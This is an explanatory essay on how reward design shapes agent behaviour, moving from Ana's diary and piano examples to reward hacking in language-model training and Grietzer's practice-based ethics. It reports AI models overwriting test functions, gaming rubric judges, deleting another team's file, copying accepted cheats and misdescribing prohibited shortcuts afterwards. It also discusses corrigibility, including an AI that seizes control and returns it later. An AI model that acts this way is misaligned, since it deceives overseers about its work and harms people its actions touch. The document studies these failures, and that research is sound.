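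The terror bomber case shows how much this depends on the hard cases above. When a bomb tears a body apart, it is unclear whether the death is a further effect or is simply what being torn apart is for a human being. Biology makes it impossible to have one without the other, but that impossibility may be more like the gas law than like the club's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect reports that the closeness problem has not been clearly resolved. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), which defends the doctrine, argues that critics have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness.

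Warren Quinn avoided the question by basing the distinction on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves her purpose and harms them. The terror bomber does this even if he needs the civilians only to seem dead. Shelly Kagan's discussion of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others creates a difficulty for this view. The soldier deliberately involves himself in what kills him, yet defenders of double effect usually treat his death as a side effect. Quinn's proposal also applies only to harm, so it can't be used to decide whether Ana intends her golf as part of her holiday.

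Ward and colleagues deal with a related case by modelling what the agent believes. In a standard philosophical example, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man doesn't know that they are the same person, so his own model has a separate variable for each, and he doesn't intend the pedestrian's death. Ana knows that her raised hand is a vote, so modelling her beliefs wouldn't excuse her.

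With an AI system, it may be unclear which case applies. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under their behavioural test, if an agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. By this test, GPT-4 seems to have intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest two other explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, like the man who didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have already known what the translation amounted to, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. They say that on the second explanation, teaching the user may have been intentional.

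## How the encoding changes what an agent does

An agent rewarded for an activity behaves the same as one rewarded for a fact the activity leaves behind, as long as the activity is the only way to produce that fact. If there is another way to produce it, the two agents can behave very differently, as some small calculations about Ana's piano playing show. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide what to reward in training.

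### Substitution and stopping

Suppose Ana keeps a practice diary. One modeller gives her a reward of 10 for the record fact "piece played", which is true in the model whenever the diary has an entry for the piece. Another gives her 10 for playing the piece. In both models, the effort of playing subtracts 4 from her total, and writing a false entry subtracts 1.

| Choice | If the fact earns 10 | If playing earns 10 |
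|---|---|---|
| Play the piece | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Falsify the diary | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Ana would play the piece, so the first model is wrong about her. But a designer who trains a program on the first reward should expect the program to falsify the diary.

A bigger reward wouldn't help by itself. If the fact earns *R*, playing is worth *R* − 4 and falsifying is worth *R* − 1, so falsifying is better by 3 whatever *R* is. The designer could raise the amount subtracted for falsifying from 1 to more than 4, or have someone check the diary. If a check catches a false entry with probability *p* and cancels a reward of 10, falsifying is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1, which is less than the 6 from playing when *p* is above 0.3. With a reward of 100, *p* only has to be above 0.03, so a bigger reward does help if someone is checking.

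Some substitutes don't involve a false record. If the reward is for having Schubert playing in the living room at eight o'clock, Ana can put on a recording. That would be fine if she wanted music for a dinner party, but not if she wanted to play the piece herself.

The two rewards also differ in when they give the agent a reason to stop. Once "piece played" is true, playing again brings a penalty of 4 and no reward, even if Ana has the whole evening free. If a friend has already filled in the diary, the agent has no reason to play. A reward of 10 for every hour that the fact remains true doesn't change this, although it gives the agent a reason to guard the diary.

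When playing earns the reward, each further performance earns another 6. This is reasonable for a free evening, but the agent would keep playing late into the night unless the modeller included a penalty for tiredness.

### Postponement

Rewarding the playing itself removes the incentive to falsify the diary, but an agent may still put off playing. Suppose Ana has ten free hours and gets a reward of 1 for each hour she plays. She can also spend an hour preparing, for example by tuning the piano. An hour of preparation brings no reward itself, but it doubles the reward for every later hour of playing. If she prepares for the first *k* hours and plays for the rest, her total reward is 2ᵏ(10 − *k*).

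| Hours preparing | Hours playing | Reward per hour of playing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 7 | 3 | 128 | 384 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | 512 |
| 9 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

The best plans leave only one or two hours for playing. With *n* hours left at a reward of 1 per hour, playing for all of them earns *n*, while preparing for one more hour and then playing earns 2(*n* − 1). Preparing is better whenever *n* is greater than 2. If Ana had a hundred hours, she would prepare for 98 or 99 of them.

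Few preparations double the value of everything that follows. If an hour of preparation adds only 10%, it is worthwhile with *n* hours left when 1.1(*n* − 1) is greater than *n*, which is when *n* is more than 11. With ten hours, Ana should start playing at once, but with fifty she should prepare for the first 39 or 40.

If there is no final hour, the doubling can lead the agent to postpone playing forever. With a discount factor of γ per hour, each extra hour of preparation multiplies the expected return by 2γ. When γ is above 0.5, one more hour of preparation is always better, so there is no best plan, and an agent that keeps choosing the better option never plays. A γ of 0.5 or less solves this problem, but then a reward ten hours away counts for at most 1/1,024 of its value, so the agent would hardly plan ahead.

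A modeller can also reward preparation if it is part of the end. Practising scales is part of a musical life, so the modeller could reward those hours in their own right. Tuning the piano probably isn't, but an agent that maximises its total reward for playing will still put off playing to do it.

### Scoring final results

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on the final result, the steps that led to it, or what the answer contains.

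*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier judges the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier might compare a number with the known solution or run a program through a set of tests. Such rewards take little effort to produce when a verifier is available, but they don't identify which step caused the result. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that they are hard to exploit if the verifier is trustworthy.

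An outcome reward can ignore the working when someone only wants the answer to a sum, because the working is then a causal means. But if a student wants a proof, the working is part of what she asked for, and a reward based only on the outcome still gives full credit to a nonsensical argument with a correct last line.

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with an unreliable verifier. The experiment rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming exercises, but the model could also earn the reward by overwriting run_tests(), the function that evaluated its work. It learned to do this in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards did it 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

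Overwriting the test function is like falsifying Ana's diary, since both record a success that didn't happen. The designer can prevent this, just as a modeller can remove "sign a scorecard" from a list of actions, but the agent is still rewarded for whatever passes the tests.

### Scoring steps by where they lead

A process reward scores each intermediate step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites an early example, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues, which showed that feedback on individual steps could improve mathematical reasoning. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) then produced step scores without human labels. Training on these scores raised the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set.

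Process rewards sound as if they would treat steps as parts of a good solution, but many of them measure something causal. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the quality of step *t* as

*q*ₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | problem and steps 1 to *t*).

A step's score is the value of the state it leads to, as in the value equation for reward functions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. One estimates it by having a model continue the solution several times from that point and taking the fraction of continuations that end correctly. Li and colleagues used training data with 16 continuations for each point, so a step from which 12 succeed gets 0.75.

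Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate, and another sixteen might give 10 or 14 successes. Li and colleagues therefore trained a scorer to predict both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. They tested it by having a model write 16 solutions to each problem and using the scorer to pick one. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, a single attempt was right 18.08% of the time. A standard step scorer raised this to 21.38%, and theirs raised it to 25.66%. Across four sets of problems and four versions of the scorer, their method beat the standard one by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average.

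A step with a high chance of success isn't necessarily correct. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but the result is right, so nearly every continuation will end correctly and the step will score close to 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes these two senses of a step score in a footnote and scores whether the step itself is correct, so crossing out the sixes would score 0.

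Correctness is closer to a constitutive standard, at least for a proof, because an argument with an invalid step isn't a proof of its conclusion. But a correct step can still be useless. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success, gives the example of restating the question. This step gets no credit because a capable model could solve the problem equally well without it.

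*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) treats the two senses as equivalent by assuming that a solution reaches the right answer if and only if every step is right. If 1 − *h*(*t*) is the chance that step *t* is right given that all the earlier ones were, the step's reward is log(1 − *h*(*t*)). The rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance that the final answer is right. For steps with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is log 0.36. Each reward is a change in a potential, as in reward shaping, so the steps have no value apart from the answer they lead to. The assumption fails for 16/64 and whenever a model corrects an earlier mistake.

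### Listing what a good answer contains

Many questions have no single answer that a program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer *y* to a question *x* satisfies each item. If *c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) is 1 when the answer satisfies item *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the item's weight, the reward is

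*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential items: using the right formula and recommending a safe dose for the first four hours. Three important items cover the calculation steps, the patient's data and the reason for correcting the acidity only partly at first. An optional item covers interpreting a test result, and a "pitfall" item covers failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

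In one version of the method, essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. An answer that gives the right dose and nothing else earns 1.0/5.3, or about 0.19, whereas an outcome reward for the dose would give it 1.

These items are closer to constitutive means than anything in the other two kinds of score. An answer that contains the reason for a partial correction already has that part of a good explanation, and nothing further has to happen. But the reward represents a whole poorly because it is a weighted sum, in which "essential" means only that an item has a large weight. An answer with a wrong dose could kill the patient and still earn 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81, if it gets everything else right.

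Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge rate an answer very low for a wrong dose, even if the rest is good. This version did best overall. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

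Some of the benefit may have come from the expert answers used to write the rubrics. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without them. Training with a plain rating gave 23.9%, and training with a rating that compared each answer with a reference answer gave 31.7%.

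A rubric can also reward habits that make no difference to the final result. *PAPO* (2026) combined outcome rewards with scores for the reasoning, which were higher when a solution included a check of its answer. The model trained this way wrote out a check in 47.7% of its solutions, compared with 22.7% for a model trained on outcomes alone, on competition mathematics problems that both models solved. An outcome reward couldn't have favoured the checked solutions, because both models' answers were correct.

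A rubric can include items that are not parts of a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an outcome reward is a rubric with one item, such as "the program passes the tests". A modeller could also include "the patient recovers" in a rubric, which would be an effect of a good answer.

### Passing tests without doing the task

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the test.

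| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a low rate may matter in practice because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to a warning from Gray Swan quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

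The definition of cheating includes false records, tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion did free up space, so it would satisfy a goal state that mentioned only free space.

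An agent can also get a correct result by looking up the answer instead of working it out. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test problem with information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have, and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test imitates. A copied solution doesn't show the evaluators whether the agent can solve the problem itself, although it might satisfy someone who only wanted the software fixed.

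Other tests offer both kinds of shortcut. *EvilGenie* (2025) adapts programming problems so that an agent can pass or get around the tests without solving the problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models opportunities to infer answers from nearby data, tamper with evaluation functions or skip verification steps. Skipping verification may leave the final report unchanged, so an evaluator who checks only the report can't tell whether the agent did the verification.

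Such omissions also make cheating hard to measure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. This monitor could miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the study took prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

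These figures describe finished models and don't show which rewards produced the behaviour. NIST explains that reinforcement learning can lead a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward, and that developers increasingly use this kind of training for software tasks. The calculation about Ana's diary shows why a model could end up with such a solution. Differences in what developers rewarded could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but so could differences in loopholes, monitoring, instructions or later training.

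### Satisfying a rubric without answering well

A rubric item may describe part of a good answer, but a model is rewarded for whatever convinces the judge that the part is there. The judge's verdict is therefore another record that a model can learn to falsify. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed during training that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. To measure how much such claims affected the scores, the researchers had a judge regrade these answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and not to reward the claims alone.

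Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge gives undeserved credit. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training iterations, they asked three leading models to check the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

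With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one of an item's two requirements. Others were given for claims that the judge inferred from the context but that weren't in the answer.

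Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the stronger judge. The three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubrics, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

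The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Items that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, while items that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

A list of parts can easily leave out how they fit together. A rubric for Ana's holiday might award points for golf, a good dinner, a museum, a boat trip and a late morning. She could get full marks by cramming all five into one exhausting day. The modeller could add an item against rushing, but it is hard to list in advance all the other ways to spoil a holiday.

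Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence on this point is correlational. They didn't change the balance of the rubrics to see whether the answers improved, they trained only once in each setting, and the three leading models may share some of the training judge's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, partly avoid this problem by giving the judge a known bias. They can then see when a model begins to exploit it, and compare how easily models discover and exploit different biases.

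*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores on unfamiliar questions, but warns that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth either. Using a stronger judge is like checking Ana's diary more carefully. False entries can become less likely to earn a reward, but the reward still depends on what the checker believes.

### Other causes of cheating

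Models given the same training can be about equally able to find exploits that substitute for the intended solution, but differ in how often they use them unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that researchers fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

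*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that rates of cheating also changed considerably with the wording of the prompt, although OpenAI's o3 often cheated even when told not to.

Agents may also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

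The payoffs in the diary example could explain why agents copy an accepted cheat, since the record shows that it works. They don't explain why most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid changed only its label from "accepted" to "rejected". If a check is certain to catch a false entry, falsifying the diary earns −1 and playing earns 6. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record.

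## Goals that include the manner of pursuing them

The models so far start with something an agent wants and rank its actions by how well they serve that goal. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals in this sense, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Grietzer holds that people instead take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art. The
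term is adapted from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and here it means a network of actions, habits, resources and standards of judgement that keeps itself going and develops. A rational action is part of its practice, roughly as a note is part of a melody.

The argument starts from a dilemma about the good life. Suppose Ana has a frank talk with a friend. If the talk is good only because she chose it rationally, it becomes a kind of ritual, and it no longer matters whether the friendship deepens. If it is good only for what it causes, it is hard to say where the good of friendship lies, since the same would be true of the later talks it leads to. Grietzer answers that the talk is part of the friendship and also strengthens it, just as Ana's piano practice is both a part and a cause of her musical life. He sums up this pattern as "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about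 honesty promotes honesty honestly.

### Mathematics as a practice

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao gives an open-ended list of 21 kinds of quality, including rigour, elegance, depth and clear exposition. Mathematicians don't agree on how to weigh them, but Tao observes that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in others.

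His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Szemerédi's proof was hard to follow, but it included a lemma about very large networks that had many unexpected uses. Furstenberg then found a second proof using a different branch of mathematics, and Gowers found another that gave much better numerical bounds. Green and Tao drew on several of these lines of work to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. They also used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error.

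Tao also imagines a field that keeps finding shorter and more elegant proofs of classical results but never produces anything new. Each proof is good by itself, yet the field is in decline. He concludes that the quality of a piece of mathematics depends partly on its place in a larger "mathematical story".

Grietzer turns this into a set of conditions. Excellent mathematical work builds on earlier excellent work and tends to bring about later excellent work that builds on it. It usually has some of the qualities on Tao's list, although which ones matter most varies with the field and the period. Grietzer goes further than Tao, who offers a single underlying notion of quality only as a "tentative conjecture" and says it is hard to predict which work will lead to more.

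The link between the separate qualities and the larger story may also be weakening. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Tao argued in a 2026 lecture that AI is turning a shortage of proofs into an abundance. He warned of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being good when people make it a target. A program rewarded for correct proofs could produce thousands that nobody explains or builds on.

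### A standard that refers to itself

If excellent mathematics is partly whatever leads to more excellent mathematics, its definition is recursive, like that of "above" for stacked blocks. The recursive part alone would hold if all mathematics were excellent or if none were. A commenter on Grietzer's earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, objected that the idea seemed likely to lead to circular arguments or an infinite regress.

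The separate qualities can prevent this by giving the definition somewhere to start. Suppose that a field's score is its own merit, judged by elegance, rigour and so on, plus half the score of the field it contributes to. If two fields each have a merit of 4 and contribute to each other, then

*a* = 4 + *b*/2 and *b* = 4 + *a*/2,

so both score 8. If neither has any merit of its own, both score 0. Grietzer suggests in a note that methods like PageRank, which scores web pages by the scores of the pages that link to them, might explain how people build up their larger standards from simpler ones. He doubts that this is the full story.

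A practice also has to satisfy what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. Among the practice's actions, those that are best by its standard must also be roughly the best at producing more of the same excellence. The condition covers only ordinary circumstances. In his counterexample, a billionaire promises to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would then do more for mathematics than any theorem, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

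Meeting the condition doesn't make something worth pursuing. Invested money, for example, usually produces more money and pays for many other goods. Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" also promote themselves, and he treats his conditions as necessary, not sufficient.

Grietzer nevertheless thinks that usefulness is evidence of a deeper value. People often defend research in quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is all that matters. A typical consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would suspect them of counting the same value twice. Grietzer takes the technology as a sign that the research belongs to a flourishing whole. But the research would have led to the same technology even if it were only a means to it.

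### A rule with two limits

Kindness and honesty have no field of their own, since people can do almost anything kindly or unkindly. For such qualities Grietzer proposes an explicit rule. Let *x*(*a*) be how kind an action is, and let *F*(*a*) be the total kindness that the agent expects of its own later actions if it does *a*. The agent chooses the action with the highest

*U*(*a*) = *f*(*x*(*a*)) + *g*(*F*(*a*)),

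where *f* and *g* both have upper limits and the limit on *g* is lower. He doesn't specify the functions. Suppose that *f* simply gives an action's kindness on a scale from 0 to 10, and that *g* is a tenth of the expected later total, up to a maximum of 3. Ana has three ways to spend her Saturday.

| Option | Kindness now | Later total | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a neighbour move house all day | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
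| Help until lunch, then take a first-aid class | 8 | 28 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Bully a rival out of a job at a children's charity | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 5 |

Ana takes the class because her neighbour loses little and the class lets her help many more people later. She refuses to bully her rival, although the job would give her years of opportunities to be kind. An agent that only maximised the future total would bully the rival, and so would one that added present and future kindness without limits, since 1,002 is far more than 36 or 19.

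Ana will not give up more than 3 points of present kindness for any future, however good. The class earns 2.8 of those points, so an option has to score above 7.8 for present kindness to beat the class. The lower cap also prevents the endless postponement in the piano-tuning example. If tuning has no musical value of its own, it can earn at most 3 points, so Ana starts playing once playing is worth more than that.

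The rule counts only the agent's own later actions, but promoting kindness should include promoting it in others. In a note, Grietzer suggests adding a third term for other people's actions.

### Breaking one's own plans

The larger term always applies to the agent's current choice, so the agent's ranking of two plans can reverse when the time comes to act. Suppose Ana learns on Monday that her first-aid exam is on Tuesday evening, at the same time as a friend's birthday dinner. Missing the dinner for the exam would score only 2 for kindness, but the certificate would bring her later total to 26. Going to the dinner would score 9 for kindness, with a later total of 10.

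| Plan for Tuesday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Take the exam | (2 + 26)/10 = 2.8 | 2 + 2.6 = 4.6 |
| Go to the dinner | (9 + 10)/10 = 1.9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

On Monday both events are in the future, and Ana plans to take the exam. On Tuesday she goes to the dinner, although she has learned nothing new.

If she foresees this, she has a reason on Monday to restrict her later choices, perhaps by asking a colleague to drive her straight from work to the exam. She would give up as much as 0.9 points of Monday's kindness to arrange it. An AI system that followed the rule would have the same reason to restrict its later choices, though the limit of 3 keeps down how much it would give up to do so.

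The conflict disappears if Ana can move the exam to Thursday and still go to the dinner, leaving a little early to study. If this plan scores 8.5 with a later total of 25, it is worth 3 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, making it the best plan on both days. Grietzer calls actions that are very kind and also strongly promote kindness "excellently kind", and thinks they are almost always available. Ana's reliability therefore depends on her circumstances as well as on the rule.

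A modeller could remove the inconsistency by giving every action, present or future, the same weight. But then the 1,000 points would count in full, and Ana would bully her rival. The modeller could instead forbid any action that scores below 5, now or later. Ana would then rule out the exam on Monday as well. However, Grietzer hopes to do without fixed prohibitions of this kind, because many researchers expect an advanced AI to find ways around them.

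### How deep the mismatch goes

Grietzer claims a "type mismatch" between how people value their practices and how a utility maximiser values outcomes. Yet his own rule assigns a number to each action and picks the action with the highest. In his notes he accepts that reasoning of this kind can still count as maximising expected utility, and that some utility function fits any behaviour. The mismatch must therefore be with something narrower than expected utility maximisation in general.

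One note defines a consequentialist, in Grietzer's sense, as an agent whose utility for a complete course of events changes little if the only thing altered is whether the agent performs the action it is considering. By that definition, Ana wasn't a consequentialist even when she assigned 10 to "rested by golf" and 4 to "rested by pill", because much of the value depended on the golf itself. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* describes the target differently, as utility functions that divide the world into separate pieces and add up their values. Ana's wish to play a full round of golf, when neither set of nine holes is worth anything to her alone, doesn't fit that form either. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences.

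His rule also differs from an ordinary utility function in that its ranking changes from one day to the next. On Monday, Tuesday's kindness counts for a tenth of its score, and on Tuesday it counts in full. The past is the same and Ana has no new information, so no single utility function over whole histories could rank the exam first on Monday and the dinner first on Tuesday. But this reversal comes from the special weight on the present action and doesn't depend on the action being part of anything. A rule that gave the same weight to present comfort would have the same result.

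### What counts as doing mathematics

An AI mathematician that promoted mathematics only by doing mathematics would try to influence the future through good theorems and not, for instance, by seizing computers. This requires a distinction between actions that count as doing mathematics and actions that don't. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He asks the same about an AI that opens a Python console, searches the web for papers or "harvests Earth for compute".

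Under a rule with limits of 10 and 3, it matters a lot whether opening a console counts as a separate action. If it does, it has no mathematical quality and can earn at most 3. Writing out a routine lemma might earn 4, so the AI would never open the console, even for a calculation that an important proof needed. The modeller could instead treat opening the console as part of working on a proof that scores 9, but then acquiring a thousand computers might count as part of the proof too. The limits restrict how much quality the AI will give up for the future, but they don't determine what the quality score applies to.

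The division into actions also causes trouble for kindness. Ana refuses to bully her rival because bullying scores 2 + 3 = 5, while being pleasant scores 9 + 1 = 10. Suppose she could get the same job through fifty small slights, each of which scores 7.5 for kindness. If she expects to commit all of them, each one scores 7.5 + 3 = 10.5, so she would commit every slight without ever scoring the bullying as a whole. To prevent this, the modeller has to score all fifty slights as one action.

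Grietzer considers such questions complex but not meaningless. A practice may resemble an organism, whose internal workings we can distinguish from the food it takes in. He proposes that activities such as building offices for mathematicians or coaching athletes are "support practices" with standards of their own. This still leaves a problem. In his example, an AI marriage therapist on Mars strips Earth for computing power to help one couple, and its standards as a therapist don't cover the people on Earth.

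His solution is to require kindness, honesty and respect in every practice, including the supporting ones. Even if acquiring computers isn't part of mathematics, it would still have to be done kindly, and stripping Earth to get them would be very unkind. This removes the need for a boundary around each practice, but someone still has to decide how kind each action is and where it begins and ends.

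### Preferences about what happens along the way

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) draws a simpler distinction, which overlaps with much of this one, between preferences over future states and all other preferences. An agent with only the first kind compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens in the meantime.

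Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

Byrnes applies the distinction to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people shut it down or change its goals. He contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could satisfy the second by taking power now and returning it much later. He sketches an AI that rates each plan on how many paperclips it would lead to and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The AI then combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average.

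In an average, a high rating on one measure can make up for a low rating on the other. With equal weights, a plan that scores 10 for paperclips and 3 for human control gets 6.5, while a plan that scores 5 and 7 gets 6. Byrnes allows for more complicated combinations, and a lower limit on the paperclip score would reduce this danger. One commenter told him to write the proposal in mathematics for a toy environment. Another pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already defined rewards and utilities over histories, so its difficulties did not come from restricting preferences to future states.

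Byrnes's AI rates a plan as a whole, so it gives the next step no special weight, and the plan doesn't lose its appeal merely because it is time to carry it out. But his distinction concerns when something matters, and doesn't separate parts from causes. Ana's wishes to play golf and to avoid a certain airline are both preferences of the second kind, although only the golf is part of what she went for.

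Byrnes has since become less confident about combining the two kinds. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he worries that an AI's desire for some future result would eventually "win" against its virtue-like motives. An AI that wanted both to maximise pleasure and to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted, though he adds that it might turn out fine.

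A limit on the value of the future wouldn't prevent this, because every step could score well by the norms at the time. Grietzer's account contains a partial answer. He holds that a practice's standards properly develop through people's sincere attempts at excellence, and an AI that moved the norms for another purpose would not be making such an attempt. But other people might find it very hard to tell whether the AI's attempt was sincere while the norms were changing.

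### The consequentialist's answer

A consequentialist can hold that the manner of pursuing a goal matters, but only because of its results. Grietzer cites Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the point that scientists who each tried to maximise the spread of truth would predictably turn to fraud, and adds that they would also turn to threats, bribery and propaganda. A sophisticated consequentialist would therefore cultivate honest habits in science, because honest science produces more truth.

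In ordinary cases this consequentialist and Grietzer's agent behave alike, as the material efficacy condition would lead one to expect. They differ when an exception seems to pay. Suppose Ana's job at the charity would produce 1,000 points of later kindness with probability *p*, and otherwise none. Someone who maximises the total prefers bullying the rival to taking the first-aid class when

2 + 1,000*p* > 36,

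which is whenever *p* is above 3.4%. If the promised total were a million, a probability above 0.0034% would be enough. Under the rule with two limits, Ana refuses in both cases and never has to estimate *p*.

Grietzer thinks we should want an AI to behave this way. We know fairly well what it is to act kindly here and now, but the future kindness that a ruthless optimiser aimed at would probably not be the kindness we want. This is a strong reason to build an AI with such limits, and a consequentialist can accept it, since it concerns how far to trust an agent's predictions about results.

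His other reply is that the totals lose their meaning outside the practice. If someone considers Aristotle's work the greatest achievement in philosophy, should she want to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? Should she count the copies for less because their contents are the same, or give extra weight to longer traditions? Grietzer believes such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher trying to write something good never needs to ask them, because she compares only the ways her own tradition might continue.

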